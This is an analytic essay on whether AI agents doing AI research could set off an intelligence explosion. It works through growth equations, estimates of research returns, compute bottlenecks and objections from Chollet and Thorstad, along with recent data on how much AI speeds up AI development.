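AI agents now do some AI research, so their results can improve the agents that do the next round. Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

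The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that machine designs one 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of something it needs. Good guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary intellectual ability, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent, but he gave no calculation.

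### From one machine to a community

The collective version of the argument has four premises: AI systems can do AI research, many of them can work on it together, their results lead to more or better AI researchers, and progress doesn't get harder so quickly that this feedback loop stops.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put this version into equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he assumed that the world's computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that a community twice as large would do it in two. Once AI could match a human computer scientist, people could buy copies. The copies would make computing cheaper, and the same budget would then buy more copies. If c is the size of the whole community, human and artificial, relative to the human one, then

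dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1)

Here R is the yearly budget, measured by how much of the human community's capacity it could buy at the starting price. When c is large, this is the growth equation with p = 2, the exponent that von Foerster and Kremer used for population. With R at 0.1, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Cutting R to 0.01 only roughly doubles that time, because most of the growth comes from the loop rather than the budget.

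Solomonoff knew that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling, since past declines had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. His equations also assume that researchers never repeat one another's work and that each halving of cost is no harder than the one before. Most later debate has been about those two assumptions.

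Solomonoff went further in an afterthought. He expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, because all its parts could have rapid access to one another, whereas human scientists share ideas through the narrow channel of speech. He offered no measurements, and in most of the AI teams that researchers have tested, performance grows more slowly than team size.

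*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an early paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and left open whether it would be one machine or many connected ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he described a collective kind, made of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. He imagined an Earth with a million times as many people and today's means of communication. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive at once. That world would make discoveries very quickly, but the example includes no feedback loop, because nothing in it makes the population grow as a result of those discoveries.

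The AI workforce could be of a similar size. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Models use around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so that would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers. The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million and assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's AI. By comparison, leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

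### The condition for an explosion

Economists describe progress in a field with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·L^λ

A is the quality of AI software, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep improving software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain is harder than the last. The parallelisation exponent, λ, is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles their output, and below 1 if they partly duplicate or hinder one another's work.

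Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = mA for some constant m. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = θ·m^λ·A^(φ+λ)

This is the growth equation with p = φ + λ, so growth is explosive when φ + λ is above 1. The table compares two values of λ when φ is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

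| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubling the researchers | 32% more output | 52% more output |
| Growth exponent (p) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% longer | 7% shorter |
| Time for 3 doublings | 19 months | 17 months |
| Time for 10 doublings | 7.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Time for 20 doublings | 21 years | 5.6 years |

Networking can raise λ, because researchers who promptly see one another's results repeat less work. In this example, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 would turn slowing growth into a runaway. The difference would be hard to notice at first, since the two cases are only about two months apart after three doublings.

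But most improvements in communication would probably raise θ instead. A messaging system that made all groups 50% more productive, whatever their size, would speed up progress but leave p at 0.9. To raise λ from 0.4 to 0.6, a network has to multiply output by L^0.2, which is a factor of 4 with a thousand researchers and 25 with ten million, so its benefits have to keep growing with the size of the group. In the experiments, teams of agents had up to around a thousand members, and their results mostly levelled off as they grew. This suggests that λ would fall as the workforce grew, although splitting it into separate teams could avoid part of the loss.

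Even when φ + λ is below 1, switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large burst of progress. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 million equally good AI researchers would make the workforce 10,000 times larger. Under the formula, research would then go 40 times faster if λ is 0.4 and 250 times faster if λ is 0.6. With λ at 0.4, the percentage growth rate would start very high and then fall.

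### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with a simple example. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take 3 papers and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The loop explodes only if the papers needed less than double each time the number of AIs doubles. (The example leaves out duplication, so λ is 1.)

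Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/(1 − φ)

When φ is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles, so researchers can estimate r from historical data without knowing φ and λ separately. In the table's example, r is 0.8 when λ is 0.4 and 1.2 when λ is 0.6.

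Forethought collected estimates of r for several kinds of software, mostly from the research group Epoch AI. The central values were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought estimated that r for AI software as a whole was perhaps 1 to 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. In a 2025 companion study, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a chance of about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

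A later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report its 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third interval excludes a fizzle, because it lies entirely above 1.

Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and φ averages −0.01. Taken literally, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, the sort of superlinear gain that Solomonoff imagined. But computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to them may have depended on extra chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would inflate the estimate of r. If λ were 1 and φ stayed the same, p would be 0.99, just short of the threshold. The two exponents come from the same data, so correcting one would probably change the other. Even so, the result shouldn't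 count as evidence that large research communities have superlinear returns.

Using these averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress after full automation would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Extending the calculation gives an infinite value less than two months later, so anyone who uses the formula has to decide beyond what point its results are no longer credible.

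Cunningham and colleagues examine the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They estimate that efficiency has been tripling every year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which makes r about 1. At that value, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, which requires each point to make AI research about 15% more productive. They use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate the current gain at about 9% per point, enough to raise research effort by about half with each doubling of efficiency. The loop therefore falls short for now, but it seems to be getting stronger.

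The 15% requirement depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year, as one estimate for the whole development process suggests, the same formula would put the requirement at about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. If it were growing 2.5-fold a year, an estimate for pretraining alone (the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text), the requirement would be 18%. Research effort may also have sped up, which would mean a lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Overall, the loop's strength is within about a factor of two of the threshold, either above or below it.

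### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its products.

Forethought argues that a fixed stock of chips need not stop progress, because better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a more efficient method could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing. Prompting a model differently or giving it better tools requires almost no training.

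The opposing view is that small experiments are a poor guide to what works at the largest scale. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% as much computing as a full training run. A laboratory that gives up one full run can do a hundred experiments. Suppose it then finds a method that is twice as efficient and uses it to train a better model with the same computing. Its experiments also become more powerful, but each still needs 1% of the computing of a full run, so giving up one run still allows only a hundred.

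According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an intelligence explosion from software alone if experiments must grow in step with training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing would help answer this, though Cunningham and colleagues note that such an experiment would be expensive.

This dispute also affects how much networking could contribute. If ten million AI researchers share enough chips for a thousand experiments a month, a good network will prevent duplicate experiments. After that, extra researchers can help only by choosing better experiments. If ideas vary in quality as Henrich's bow-makers varied in skill, the best of N ideas improves only with the logarithm of N. λ would then be close to 0, however well the researchers communicated, and runaway growth would require φ alone to exceed 1.

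### One system, an economy or a society

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated what form an intelligence explosion would take on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought one project could build an AI able to rewrite itself, which might surpass the rest of the world within weeks or less. Hanson expected growth to spread through the economy. He argued that most innovations are small and come from many places, so a project that trades ideas with others should beat one that works alone. In his later book *The Age of Em*, an economy of simulated human brains doubles roughly every month, but no single mind takes over.

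Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in particular about whether AIs could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs would find it hard to use parts of one another's minds. Hanson thought developers would agree on standards, as other industries do. The evidence so far is mixed. Agents built by different companies can exchange results in ordinary English, but the companies guard their models and best methods.

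Suppose two laboratories share nothing and follow the same growth equation, with one slightly ahead. If p is above 1, the leader grows faster in percentage terms and its lead widens, whereas the follower catches up proportionally if p is below 1. Yudkowsky's outcome therefore requires both a runaway within one laboratory and slow leakage of ideas to its rivals. One analysis from May 2026 found that the best openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That lag is short today, but if progress sped up tenfold, four months would contain more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace. Whether Hanson's economy of sharers could survive an explosion depends on whether sharing sped up as much as research did.

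Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single mind more firmly than Hanson did, calling it "almost certainly wrong". They imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself, gives each copy part of the work and combines their answers. Any copy could do the same. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", and think designing institutions for agents deserves as much effort as designing the agents.

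Evans and colleagues draw their main evidence from individual models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Evans and colleagues claim that these chains contain something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another, and that this partly explains the models' accuracy on hard problems. In experiments, making the reasoning more conversational improved the results. Reasoning also became more conversational in models rewarded only for correct answers.

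If this holds up, it is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the next leap will come from a society of agents. The debate takes place inside one model, so a single system can apparently get the benefits of discussion on its own. The voices also share their training and probably many blind spots. The finding also concerns how well a model answers a question, not how quickly λ falls as more agents join or whether their answers produce better agents.

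The comparison with a city also suggests less runaway growth than the word "explosion" does, since cities grow with p at about 1. Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a new kind of social organisation, which they say is already here in debates inside models and in people's work with agents. A reader could agree with nearly all of their account and still expect φ + λ to stay below 1.

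### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the whole idea in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing that nobody's intelligence works in isolation. Even a gifted person depends on language, books, tools and colleagues, so new technology comes from civilisation as a whole, and no single brain could design it alone. This is a serious objection to Good's lone machine, but a much weaker one to the collective version, which also assumes that groups do the inventing.

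Chollet's other argument applies to both versions. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers for making more discoveries. Yet, he argued, exponentially growing effort has produced only steady progress, because newer problems are harder, students have more to learn, and researchers find it harder to keep up with one another as their numbers grow.

These difficulties are real, and they lower φ and λ. But scientific discoveries don't produce new scientists in any quantity, and that is the part of the loop that matters most here. Forethought reports that the cost of computing historically halved about seven times for each doubling of total spending on chip research, which corresponds to an r of about 7. This didn't set off a runaway, because chips couldn't do chip research. Slow progress by human scientists is therefore evidence about r, and in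 some fields r looks high enough for a runaway if AI could replace the people.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that a claim this extraordinary needs unusually strong evidence and doesn't have it. He pointed out that good ideas become harder to find. For example, to keep doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also cited bottlenecks and physical limits, and argued that exponential growth in computing power has often led to only steady gains in what computers can do.

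Some of this evidence is compatible with an explosion. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over four decades while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. If each doubling of software also doubled the number of AI researchers, the supply would grow much faster than the need. AI software may be harder to improve than chips, though, and the estimates of r between 1 and 2 suggest that it is.

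Steady gains from exponential growth in computing don't settle the question either. The Epoch Capabilities Index behaves as Thorstad describes, with each doubling of computing adding about the same number of points. But Cunningham and colleagues find that a runaway is still possible if each point raises research productivity enough. So far, the evidence on how much each point raises it comes mainly from what people report about their own work.

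Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because a feedback loop can run only as fast as its slowest essential step. His demand for strong evidence also seems fair when the methods fit three or four exponents to a few years of data. That demand would count against confidence in an explosion, but the central estimates are too close to the threshold to justify confidence that progress would fizzle out.

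### What recent data show

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but have doubled about every three months since 2024. Progress has therefore accelerated, at least on the mostly software-related tasks that METR uses.

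The clearest sign that AI is contributing is Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision. The share had been 1% in March, according to Chan and colleagues.

Speed doesn't rise in proportion to the share of the work Claude does. If people did the other 74% at their usual pace, and the two parts had to be done in sequence, the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), even if Claude did its 26% instantly. At a share of 95%, the limit would be twentyfold. Most of the acceleration could come late, as AI takes over the last tasks, so a modest effect now is weak evidence of what full automation would do. The limit doesn't apply to extra projects that nobody would have attempted without AI.

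Neither the time horizons nor Anthropic's figure isolates the effect of networking. Over the same period, companies also bought more chips, hired more people, found better training methods and improved individual models. Teams of agents may have helped, but a laboratory in which every agent worked alone could have produced the same curves. A company could test this by running the earlier comparison of connected and unconnected agents on its own research projects. That would show whether the advantage of sharing grows with the number of agents, as a higher λ requires.

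The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models on the results. AI research involves a lot of programming, so a narrow acceleration could still drive the loop. But it also requires judging which questions are worth asking, and progress at that is much harder to check.

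### After a crossing

If φ + λ did rise above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose training a model involves two computations that use the same amount of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that one to a tenth of its compute would make the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient. Even eliminating it would only double the efficiency, so the loop would eventually stall until AI learned to improve the other computation.

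A network of AI researchers could go through a similar spurt. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the gain that better AI could bring to research from the share of it that survives the development process. Suppose the potential gain is 1.5 times what the self-improvement loop needs to sustain itself, but errors, duplicated work and unread results waste half of it, leaving 0.75. If better communication raised the surviving share to 80%, the gain would reach 1.2 and the loop would start. Communication could then save at most the remaining 20%, so any strengthening beyond that would have to come from somewhere else.

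Time is another limit, since a frontier training run can take three months or more. If every improvement required such a run, there could be at most four rounds a year. Each round might still bring a larger gain than the last, so progress could accelerate, but it couldn't reach infinity in finite time. Forethought replies that developers could use some of their gains to save time. For example, a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could make the next run a third as long and leave ten times as much effective computing for the model. Some experiments can't be shortened this way, especially those involving patients, crops or a new chip factory.

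Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish an acceleration in algorithmic progress from one that reaches the wider economy. The loop needs only the skills used in AI research, so AI could become vastly better at designing AI while clinical trials still slowed progress in medicine. If AI also became more useful elsewhere, the extra revenue could pay for more chips. That would ease the shortage of computing power and might restart the loop, but only as fast as people could build chip factories and power stations.

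A feedback loop that slows down could still change a great deal. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. People living through that year might find it hard to tell a bounded burst from the start of a runaway.

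In the long run, r has to fall below 1, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought expects training the first fully automated researchers to take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. With φ + λ at 1.1 and a first doubling that takes six months, software would reach a limit of a thousand times its starting level in 3.7 years. Reaching a limit of a million times that level would take only 1.9 years longer.
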